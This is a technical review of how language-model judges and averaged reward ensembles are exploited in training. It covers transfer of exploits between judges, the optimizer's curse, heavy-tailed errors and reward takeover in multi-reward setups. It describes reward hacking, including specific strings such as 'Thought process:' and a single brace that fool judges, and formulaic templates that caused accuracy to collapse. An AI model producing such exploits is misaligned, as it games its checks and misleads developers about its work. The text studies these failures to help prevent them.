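A judge can also share mistakes with the model whose outputs it scores. Kim and colleagues describe how a judge that checks answers against its own marks a wrong answer as right when both models make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models' answers and found that all nine tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.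 After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

When members of an ensemble resemble the model being trained, they may all overlook the mistakes they share with it. Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when the two made different mistakes. This gives developers a reason to look for judges that differ from the trained model as well as from each other.

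### Whether an exploit transfers to other judges

A more direct test is to check whether outputs that fool one judge also fool others. Some crude exploits work across model families. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that large Llama and Qwen judges accepted the words "Thought process:", with no solution after them, as a correct answer 60–90% of the time across the benchmarks tested.

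Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found much larger differences among judges that check math answers. They tested the judges with 14 kinds of empty or manipulative responses on 471 problems. The table shows how often five of the judges accepted two of these kinds.

| Judge | A single opening brace | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
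| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.4% or less | 0.4% or less |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |

A judge's model family was a poor predictor of which loopholes would fool it. The last two judges come from the same developer and year, but only one accepted the brace. R1-Distill-Verifier is a fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model below it in the table, and fine-tuning made it much easier to fool.

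Which loophole a trained model exploits also depends on the model itself. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest product was the first exploit in all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, while the pattern the judge accepted most often was first in only 6 of them. The original model had produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers had to add them to the starting model's training examples.

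If the reward were the mean of the five judges' scores in the table, a single brace would earn about 0.32 of the full reward and "Thought process:" about 0.21. In this kind of training, a response becomes more common only if it earns more than the average response to the same problem. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges initially accepted 19–23% of responses.

If the average reward under the five judges were similar, the brace would still be a useful exploit, while "Thought process:" would bring roughly no gain. A pattern that fooled only one of the five judges could earn at most 0.2, so it would no longer be worthwhile unless the problems were so hard that honest answers almost never succeeded.

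But these are fixed strings, and training can produce subtler exploits. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), researchers trained models against Qwen judges of three sizes, then showed a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled them. Answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge transferred little. The Llama judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 in two cases on the study's index of how far a judge is fooled. Answers that fooled the two larger Qwen judges transferred in part, with scores from 0.07 to 0.36.

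Training fooled the larger Qwen judges to a lesser degree, but the answers that did fool them were more likely to fool an outside judge too. This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The evidence is weak because the test used only one outside judge. The study also misread some correct answers as wrong in the runs with the largest Qwen judge, which makes it look as if answers fooled both judges more often than they did.

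Mahmoud and colleagues measured transfer during training. At every checkpoint, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three outside judges rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

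Most of what the model eventually learned from the weak judge therefore fooled none of the outside judges. But those judges were better as well as different, so the experiment can't show that a different judge of equal ability would have caught as much. It also can't measure how often the training judge and the whole panel made the same mistake.

The two training judges failed in similar ways. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases the response met only part of the criterion, in 35% the judge credited something the response had not stated, and in 29% the response matched the topic but not the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, in nearly the same proportions. The two judges may still have misjudged different responses. Both come from OpenAI, so another company's judge might fail in different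 proportions.

The rubrics' omissions also misled judges from different companies. These outside judges preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise.

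*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports wider transfer. Researchers trained models against judges that reason before giving a score. The models learned to write adversarial outputs that scored well with the study's gold-standard judge and on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark graded by a language model. The study concludes that even strong judges such as GPT-4.1 are vulnerable to such outputs.

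Outputs that fool a weak or narrowly trained judge often seem not to fool other judges, so averaging its scores with theirs should help. Outputs that fool a strong judge may be more likely to fool other strong judges, but only a few experiments support this.

### Measuring errors on optimized outputs

Correlations measured on ordinary outputs can miss rare exploits that the judges share. They can also make an ensemble look worse than it is, because all the judges may be inaccurate on the same ambiguous questions, which raises the correlation even if each has different loopholes.

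Researchers could settle this by measuring transfer directly. They would train a separate model against each judge and use an anchor to check the outputs at several stages. For outputs optimized against judge i, the transfer to judge j is

T = (rise in judge j's average error) / (rise in judge i's average error)

where both rises are measured from the starting model's outputs. T is 0 if judge j is no more wrong than before, and 1 if the outputs fool it as much as they fool judge i. If T is the same for every other member, the equal-weight average overrates the outputs by

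(1 + (J − 1)T) / J

times as much as judge i does. With five members, this is 0.28 for T = 0.1 and 0.60 for T = 0.5.

The formula has the same form as the one for the variance of an averaged error, with T in place of ρ. If quality and errors are normally distributed, quality is unrelated to the errors, and the judges have equal error variances, then best-of-K selection gives T = ρ for any K. A T above ρ would mean that the judges share the errors optimization finds more than they share errors on ordinary outputs. A T below ρ would mean that optimization mostly finds errors specific to one judge, and that averaging protects better than ρ implies.

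The anchor should be human ratings or answers that a program can check. The judges should be about equally accurate on ordinary outputs, so that the effect of using different judges can be separated from the effect of using better ones. They should range from models that differ only by seed to models from different families, with both shared and separate rubrics. Each judge would also need several training runs. Lyu and colleagues' runs usually turned up only one or two exploits each, so thousands of outputs from a single run may repeat one mistake.

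*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* comes closest to this design, but it tested transfer only from Qwen judges to one Llama judge. Even a full set of such measurements would probably understate the risk to an ensemble, because a model trained against one judge gets no extra reward when its exploit also fools the others. Training against the mean of all the judges does give that extra reward, since averaging doesn't reduce errors that the judges share.

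## What stronger optimization does to an averaged error

Averaging lowers v, the variance of the combined error over typical outputs. How much this helps under optimization depends on the errors among the highest-scoring outputs, and on whether a longer search or more training keeps finding larger ones.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose someone estimates the values of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect, the optimizer's curse, in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so

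estimate of A − value of A ≥ estimate of B − value of B

The true values alone determine which option is B, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors sometimes lead to the wrong choice.

The winning estimate is more inflated when there are more options. If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average with three options and by 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce this bias. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the values are 1 apart, the best option wins 73% of the time and the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 on average (corrected from 0.22 in the original paper). When they are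 3 apart, the best option wins 98% of the time and the average bias is 0.07.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to favor overestimated options when errors differ between options, but not when every option has the same error. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average if the errors are independent, but correct on average if they are always equal.

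Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation and choosing by the result, which pulls high estimates back toward the average. This removes the systematic disappointment if the prior is right. But when every candidate's score is equally noisy, all the scores shrink by the same proportion, so the developer gets the same output with a less inflated score.

### The best of K with normal errors

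For best-of-K selection, a simple model gives exact results. Suppose the candidates' quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and the ensemble's error is normal with variance v and unrelated to quality. The combined score then has variance 1 + v. Let m be the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, so that the highest score averages m√(1 + v). On average, a fraction 1/(1 + v) of any score is quality and the rest is error. The selected output therefore has

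true quality = m / √(1 + v)

overstatement = vm / √(1 + v)

With 32 candidates, m is about 2.07. If each signal's error has variance σ² = 1, the results are:

| Reward signal | v | True quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Four independent signals | 0.25 | 1.85 | 0.46 |
| Four signals with ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| Unlimited signals with ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.84 |

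Averaging reduces overstatement much more than it raises quality. Four correlated signals cut overstatement by 31% and improve quality by 11%. Afrin and Shihab observed a similar pattern with real reward models, where larger panels reduced overstatement faster than they improved the selected answers. When the combined score moves closer to an anchor, developers shouldn't expect the outputs to improve as much.

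The gain in quality is still worth having. A single signal would need about 57 candidates instead of 32 to match the four correlated signals, and about 140 to match four independent signals.

Raising K changes only m, which grows slowly, from 2.07 at 32 candidates to 3.85 at 10,000. Quality and overstatement both grow in proportion to m, here by a factor of 1.86. With one signal, both rise to 2.72. True quality never falls in this model, so the decline researchers see in practice must have another cause, such as errors that depend on quality, are occasionally enormous, or grow as outputs move away from the reward models' training data.

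### Errors that depend on quality

An error can cause a decline in quality even if it has normal tails and averages zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a signal that measures very good and very bad outputs exactly but is unreliable in between. Quality again has variance 1. The signal's error has variance 4 for outputs with quality between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. A very high score is more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large positive error than from an excellent output.

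The table extends the example to ensembles to show when averaging can stop the decline. It lists the average quality of outputs with a combined score of 2, 3 or 4.

| Reward signal | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Five signals with ρ = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Five independent signals | 1.34 | 1.90 | 2.48 |

Averaging five independent signals reduces the error variance for mediocre outputs from 4 to 0.8. This is below the variance of quality itself, so at high scores lucky errors become rare faster than excellent outputs do, and quality keeps rising. With ρ = 0.5, the error variance is 2.4 for five signals and stays above 2 however many are averaged. Quality still falls as the score rises from 2 to 4, though less steeply. In this example, a large enough ensemble prevents the decline only if ρ is below 0.25.

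A small average error doesn't rule out a decline either. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-K gets worse once K passes a critical size, assuming only that the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on the starting model's outputs. In their experiments on grade-school math, the accuracy of the selected solutions rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew.

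Rare, severe errors can occur even when ε² is small. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε² is 0.001, one output in 1,000 could be worthless and still score 1, with every other score correct. A search through 1,000 candidates would probably find such an output. Averaging four signals with ρ = 0.5 lowers ε² to 0.000625, so at most one output in 1,600 could be worthless and still score 1. In the worst case, the ensemble therefore allows a search through only 1.6 times as many candidates before the same failure becomes likely. This factor equals the ensemble's effective number of signals.

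Huang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every selection method, not just best-of-K. Compare the method with some better policy, and let C be the average factor by which that policy makes its own outputs more probable than the starting model does. For some rewards consistent with the error ε², the method's expected quality is lower by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.25. Averaging the four correlated signals would reduce it to 0.20. The researchers' selection method, which limits how far the selected outputs can move from the starting model's, comes close to the best possible guarantee. It also avoids the late decline, because beyond a certain point extra candidates no longer increase optimization pressure. The method works with any score, including an ensemble's mean.

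### Errors with heavy tails

Normal errors become rare very quickly as they get larger. A distribution has a heavy tail if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential, as they do when the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x³. In most such distributions, a large sum of two independent errors usually comes from one enormous error and not from two fairly large ones. More precisely,

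P(e₁ + e₂ > x) / P(e₁ > x) → 2 as x grows

because there are two chances for a single error to exceed x. Statisticians call distributions with this property subexponential.

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Among 1,000 candidates, on average one has an error above 10, while practically none has a quality above 5. The candidate with the highest score is usually the one with the largest error, and its quality is about average. Kwa and colleagues prove that when error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of outputs that reach a required score returns to the starting model's average as that score rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the error is independent of quality but has light enough tails, and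 quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit.

A KL penalty does not reliably help against heavy tails. Suppose the new model gives 1% of its probability to outputs with errors above 1,000, which the original model produced once in a billion outputs. This raises the average score by at least 10, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If the new model instead gives 0.01% of its probability to outputs with errors above 100,000, it achieves the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.0025. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily large gain in score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They add that reinforcement learning will not necessarily find such a policy.

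Averaging helps against independent heavy-tailed errors, but by a fixed factor. If the chance that one member's error exceeds x falls like 1/x^α, the mean of J members exceeds x mainly when a single member's error exceeds Jx. Any of the J members can make that error, so for large x

P(mean error > x) ≈ J · P(one member's error > Jx) = J^(1−α) · P(one member's error > x)

With four members and α = 3, averaging makes enormous errors 16 times rarer. But the probability of an error larger than x still falls like 1/x³, so searching 16 times as many candidates makes enormous errors about as likely to turn up as before. That larger search increases the KL divergence by only about 2.8. Averaging helps far more when the errors are normal. One signal's error is more than 4 standard deviations too high about once in 32,000 outputs, and averaging four independent signals makes an error of that size roughly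 50 billion times rarer.

Cautious rules such as the median do better here because they can change the exponent. If each of five members independently makes an enormous error once in 1,000 outputs, at least three will do so together, raising the median far too high, about once in 100 million outputs. With α = 3, the mean is raised that far about once in 25,000 outputs. This is a strong reason to prefer the median, but only if the members don't share their enormous errors.

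Heavy tails do not seem to explain the declines researchers have observed so far. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with two open reward models, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked approximately normal, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial text with the highest possible score. A model that produced the best string from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

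Many signals cannot have heavy tails because their scores are bounded. A judge that gives marks from 1 to 10 can't overrate an answer by more than 9 points. Reward models also appear to have light tails. Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not make quality decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the two are not independent. Outputs that score far too high may have features that people dislike.

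### Errors that grow with distance

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in their experiments to outputs moving outside the proxy's training data. In a simple model of how averaging affects this, each ensemble member has learned a slightly wrong slope in some direction, such as too many points per extra sentence. After training moves the outputs a distance d in that direction, each member's error is d times its slope error, and the ensemble's error is d times the average slope error.

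Averaging four members with independent slope errors halves the standard deviation of the slope error, so the ensemble is as inaccurate at distance 2d as a single member is at distance d. If the members' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, moving only 26% farther cancels the benefit. In a direction where all the members overestimate the slope by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce the error at any distance. Optimizing the averaged reward also tends to favor directions in which the average slope is too high.

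How long the benefit lasts depends on the optimization method. In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-K, the gain is d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If averaging halved b and left a unchanged, the peak would occur at twice the value of d, and so at four times the KL divergence. A peak at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 candidates, would move to 16, which takes about 24 million. The formula would still predict a decline beyond that point, but few developers would sample enough candidates to reach it.

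Reinforcement learning covers distance much faster. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If averaging doubled the distance at which reinforcement learning peaks, training for twice as long would reach the new peak. Gao and colleagues did not test ensembles, so their data don't show whether averaging would change b by this much.

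They did use their formula to predict the benefit of a different measure, which is to collect new human judgments on the current model's outputs and retrain the reward model. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a retrained reward model for each, the predicted gain is

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The extra term, b·d·log k, comes from starting each stage close to the new data. It depends on a and b staying the same in every stage and on the distances adding up, and Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. Retraining and averaging would address different errors, because new data reduce how far the members have to extrapolate even when they would all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

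### A general bound on overstatement

Afrin and Shihab give a limit on overstatement that does not require errors to be exactly normal. It requires them to average zero and to have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Apart from a constant that affects every answer to a prompt equally, the expected overstatement of the best of K candidates is then at most

√(2v · log K)

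The proof uses the fact that the exponential of the largest error can't exceed the sum of the exponentials of all K errors. For any positive number λ, this makes the expected largest error at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. Choosing λ = √(2·log K / v) minimizes this expression and gives the bound. The candidates' errors don't have to be independent. A similar argument shows that the selected output is worse than the best of the K candidates by at most twice the bound.

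For the four correlated signals and 32 candidates, the bound is 2.08, while the actual overstatement in the normal model is 1.01. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, and overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. The loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its own bound, so that bound is very pessimistic.

Lower variance also permits a search over more candidates. If v is divided by n, K can be raised to the power n without changing the bound. The four correlated signals have an effective number of 1.6, so they allow 32^1.6 = 256 candidates for the same bound as one signal with 32. Four independent signals allow about a million. The shape of the error distribution can matter more than the size of the ensemble, since four independent signals with heavy-tailed errors (α = 3) allowed only 16 times as many candidates as one.

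The same bound covers an adaptive search, in which earlier scores influence which candidates come next, as long as the error on the next candidate, given the search's history, still averages zero and keeps the same limit on its tails. A search that stops early when it finds a high score can satisfy this condition. But if lists score well partly because the members score them too high, a search that responds by trying more lists violates the condition, because the next error is positive on average.

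Training a model by reinforcement learning is likely to break the condition in this way, because each batch comes from a model that earlier training has made more likely to produce overrated outputs. This is a bigger problem than the number of outputs. Even for a million outputs, the bound for the four correlated signals would be only 4.2 if the condition held. But if the trained model's typical output is already overrated by 3 points, those 3 points are added to the bound. Afrin and Shihab say that their guarantee does not extend to training in which the condition can fail. Their one experiment with training, a pilot with three seeds, was too small to show whether ensembles helped.

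Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze how this feedback develops when a fixed program or judge accepts or rejects each answer. They assume this verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts and h is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − h). If p rises from 60% to 80% while h rises from 10% to 40%, the reward goes up by a third while the share of correct answers falls from 54% to 48%.

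Accepted wrong answers contribute to each training update in proportion to their share h, so a larger h creates more pressure toward wrong answers, other things being equal. The changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones can add to this pressure or oppose it, depending on whether they also favor accepted wrong answers. If an ensemble's combined score decides what to accept, averaging can lower the initial h by rejecting answers that only one member would have accepted, but it doesn't remove the feedback from wrong answers that the ensemble still accepts. A weak KL penalty limits this feedback less, which is consistent with the growing damage from reward errors that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived.

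### Four judges and a late collapse

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested an averaged reward over a long training run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems. The judge read each problem and solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". At first the model judged its own solutions, using its current parameters. The model's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the correct answers.

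When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the rewards of four judges from different developers: the model in training and fixed versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, as expected if individual errors were canceling out, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found templates that most of the judges accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

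This result is more damaging than it may look, because averaging logarithms gives a single low probability a lot of influence. Suppose three judges give a solution a 99% probability of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%. The plain average of the probabilities is about 75%, so the solution would beat one that all four judges rate at 50%. With logarithms, it scores −1.16 and loses to the other solution, which scores −0.69. The exploits succeeded even though a model can't gain much from an exploit that one judge rates very low.

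The experiment has limits as a test of averaging. One of the four judges was the model in training, so its scoring may have changed as the exploits developed. All four were small, and SmolLM3 was a poor choice in hindsight, since accuracy had already begun to decline when it was the only judge. Rentschler and Roberts did not put the judges' scores on a common scale. A stronger or more carefully scaled panel might have taken longer to exploit.

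Rentschler and Roberts found that showing a single judge the correct answers to a small, random fraction of the problems worked much better than adding judges. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when it saw answers to 1%.

The logarithm may explain why 1% was enough. Suppose the judge typically assigns an honest solution a 95% probability of being correct, and an exploit raises this to nearly 100%. The exploit then raises the log reward by about 0.05. When the judge is given the right answer, it might assign the exploit's wrong answer a probability of 0.1%, which lowers the log reward by about 6.9. If that happens on 1% of problems, the average loss is 0.069, which is larger than the gain. The model can't avoid this loss by using the exploit only on the other problems, because only the judge is given the answer. If the reward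 were the plain probability, the average loss would be only 0.01, and the exploit would still raise the average reward. The 1% figure may therefore not apply to other kinds of reward.

Moya and colleagues prove that the full training record, like the scores, cannot show which accepted answers are wrong. Their correction checks some accepted answers and uses the results to push training away from wrong answers and toward correct ones. It works if it outweighs the pressure from the flawed reward. In their language-model experiment, it reversed a decline in correctness.

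### Whether averaging prevents the decline or postpones it

In the examples above, averaging prevents a decline only when it brings the error below some threshold, as it did for the signal that was unreliable about mediocre outputs. It postpones the decline when independent errors have heavy tails or grow with distance. It may hardly delay a decline that comes from an exploit all the members reward. Rentschler and Roberts' result looks most like this last case, though they did not measure whether, or by how much, the four-judge run collapsed later than the single-judge run. Afrin and Shihab's tests with real judges used at most 32 candidates, too few to tell which case applies. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-K experiment with clean labels, optimizing the mean did not cause overoptimization with up to 12,500 candidates, but averaging may have either prevented a decline or postponed it beyond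 that point.

If a developer stops training at step 500, delaying a collapse until step 5,000 is as good as preventing it. But it is hard to know in advance which step is safe. Rentschler and Roberts point out that stopping when accuracy on held-out problems begins to fall avoids the collapse, but this requires known answers. Without them, a developer sees only that the reward is still rising.

The obvious way to test the effect of stronger optimization is to train for longer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) did this for a remedy other than averaging, training on easier programming problems. Models trained this way exploited the reward less often after 400 steps. To check whether the remedy had only delayed the exploitation, the researchers extended every run to 800 steps. They found almost no change in how often the models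 exploited the reward or in how well they performed. This is good evidence against a short delay, but it doesn't rule out a much longer one.

A similar experiment for averaging would compare ensembles of one, two, four and eight judges on problems with known answers, which the researchers would use only for measurement. They could define the onset of a collapse as the first step at which accuracy falls 5 percentage points below its peak and stays there. *SimHack* (2026) emphasizes that the onset of reward hacking varies between repeated runs of the same training recipe, so each ensemble would need many runs. The paper also emphasizes that changing the recipe can shift the onset substantially, so all the ensembles should share the same learning rate, problems and number of answers per problem. Because a smoother reward could also change how fast the model learns, the researchers should record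 the KL divergence at onset as well as the step.

Researchers would then plot, for each ensemble size, the share of runs that have not yet collapsed at each step. If averaging only postpones collapse, this share should eventually fall toward zero for every ensemble, but later for larger ones. If averaging prevents collapse, the share should level off above zero and stay there even when training continues for several times as long. If the exploits are specific to individual judges, each added judge should delay the onset of collapse. If all the judges share the exploits, adding judges beyond the first few should not delay it further.

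Twenty runs per ensemble would be a reasonable start, but even if none collapsed, the true collapse rate within that training length could still be as high as 14%. The most useful addition would be a four-judge ensemble with known answers for 1% of the problems. Rentschler and Roberts tested the ensemble and the known answers separately, so they could not tell whether using several judges adds any protection once a few answers are known.

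## Averaging signals that measure different goals

Averaging forecasts works because every forecaster is predicting the same number. If one forecaster expects the economy to grow by 2% and another expects 4%, the average of 3% may be closer to the truth than either. But if the second forecaster was predicting inflation, the average isn't an estimate of growth or inflation. Similarly, the average of a correctness score and a brevity score isn't a measure of either quality.

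Suppose one signal measures correctness, a, with error e₁, and another measures brevity, b, with error e₂. Their mean is

(a + b)/2 + (e₁ + e₂)/2

The errors can still partly cancel, but averaging does not shrink the gap between a and b, because that gap is not an error. With unlimited signals, half for each goal, the average would converge on (a + b)/2. This equals the target quality only if people value a unit of correctness exactly as much as a unit of brevity.

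The weights therefore set how much correctness to give up for a shorter answer. Past errors can't determine that tradeoff, though a forecaster can use past outcomes to learn good weights for combining forecasts. A wrong weight can also do far more harm here than in forecasting, where the added variance grows only with the square of the mistake. Suppose a careful solution is always long and is right 60% of the time, while a bare guess is always short and never right. With weight w on correctness and 1 − w on brevity, the solution's average reward is 0.6w and the guess's is 1 − w. The solution gets the higher reward at w = 0.63 and the guess does at w = 0.62, so a small change in the weight can switch a strongly optimized model from one behavior to the other.

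### Why mix different kinds of signal

The main argument for mixing different kinds of signals is that an output that exploits one may fail another. Suppose a judge gives a careful solution 0.6 and a confident wrong answer 1. A model trained on the judge alone will learn to write confident wrong answers. If developers add the score from a program that awards 1 for a correct result, a careful, correct solution earns 1.6, while the confident wrong answer still earns 1.

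But if careful solutions are right only 30% of the time, they earn 0.9 on average, and the exploit again scores higher. Including the program in a sum makes the exploit less attractive but doesn't rule it out, and it helps least on hard problems.

Image generation provides some evidence for this kind of protection. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image model only on CLIP, a score for how well an image matches its description. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while two scores for human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Including those two in the reward would have reduced the reward gained from this change. A fourth score, which also measures the match with the description, rose by 6.2%, so including it would have offered no protection. Ba and colleagues say that combining rewards only partly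 suppresses exploitation.

Rewarding a second goal can also improve performance on the first. *CORA* (Cao, Lu et al., 2026) trained models to answer questions about images and added a reward for reasoning that supports the final answer. Across four models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose in 15 of 20 comparisons, and answers that didn't follow from the reasoning became less common in 17.

The argument against mixing rewards for different goals is that a model can increase whichever reward is easiest and neglect the rest. For example, if one of the rewards is for brevity, shortening an answer raises the total whether or not the model solves the problem, and it takes much less skill than solving a hard one.

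### How scale sets the weights

Developers can also favor one goal by accident if they add raw scores that vary by different amounts. For example, two independent signals with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have variances of 1 and 25, so the second signal accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the variance of their sum. The sum has a correlation of 0.98 with the second signal and only 0.20 with the first, so choosing the highest sum is nearly the same as ignoring the first signal.

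Giving both scores the same range doesn't solve this. A reward that is always 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that earn it. If 2% of responses are correct and 50% are short, the variances are about 0.02 and 0.25. If the two rewards are independent, brevity accounts for about 93% of the variance of their unweighted sum.

This matters for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardizes their rewards within the group. Like *GDPO*, Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by standardizing each reward separately before adding them. Their main comparison was with training that had no reasoning reward, so it doesn't show how much separate standardization helped.

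Standardizing removes accidental weights, but it leaves developers to decide how much each goal should count.

### When a secondary reward takes over

In October 2026, Li, Woo and colleagues showed in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that a sum of rewards can fail badly even when one of them checks for the correct answer. They trained language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on hard math problems, using GRPO for 500 steps. The primary reward was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. In one set of runs, the secondary reward was 1 for a response under 200 tokens (word fragments). In another, it was 1 for a negative final answer, to imitate a faulty grader. Short correct solutions exist, but only about 5% of the problems have negative answers.

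The table gives the percentage of 1,498 held-out problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal average | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| 90% correctness, 10% secondary | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
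| Each reward standardized, then added | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Secondary reward only for correct answers | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

In every column, training on the equal average solved at most about a third as many problems as training on correctness alone. When the equal average included the brevity reward, responses shrank to about nine tokens, just enough for a guess. With the other secondary reward, nearly every answer became negative. The untrained 4B model is a poor baseline because its responses averaged 497 tokens, and the 512-token limit probably cut many of them off.

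The same thing happened in programming. Adding a secondary reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds made the 4B model's programs much faster. But the share of problems it solved fell from 59.3% to 35.0%, below the untrained model's 45.9%.

Li and colleagues explain the takeover with a simple model of two behaviors. With probability t, either behavior satisfies both goals. Otherwise, the easy behavior always earns the secondary reward, while the careful one earns the primary reward with probability s and nothing the rest of the time. If m is the value of satisfying one goal instead of neither, the easy behavior earns more by

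(1 − t)(1 − s)m

This is positive unless s or t equals 1. Even careful behavior that succeeds 90% of the time is at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues prove that the average GRPO update then leads to the easy behavior from any starting point, under any rule that treats the two goals alike and gives credit when only one is satisfied. This can be slow. In their calculation, it took about 10,000 updates with s = 0.9, t = 0.1 and a model that initially chose the careful behavior 45% of the time and the easy one 5%.

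The gap disappears as t approaches 1. That case is closer to having two judges with the same target, because a good answer can satisfy both.

Whether a takeover by the easy behavior is a failure depends on how much people value each goal. If correctness is worth 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the careful behavior in this example is worth 0.83 and the easy one 0.19. If people value the two goals equally, the easy behavior is better, and training has produced the behavior they want.

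### Why a smaller weight may not help

Giving the secondary reward less weight can help. In the model of two behaviors, the careful one earns more on average when the ratio of the secondary weight to the primary weight is less than s, the success rate of careful attempts. A ratio of one-ninth is low enough for problems where careful attempts succeed half the time but too high for problems where they succeed 5% of the time, and most training sets contain both.

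Standardizing the total reward within each group makes this worse. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a hard problem, all of them wrong, and four are short. The short responses get a reward equal to the secondary weight, and the others get 0. After standardization, the short responses get +1 and the others −1, whether the weight was 0.5 or 0.001. So a small weight has the same effect as a large one on problems the model never solves.

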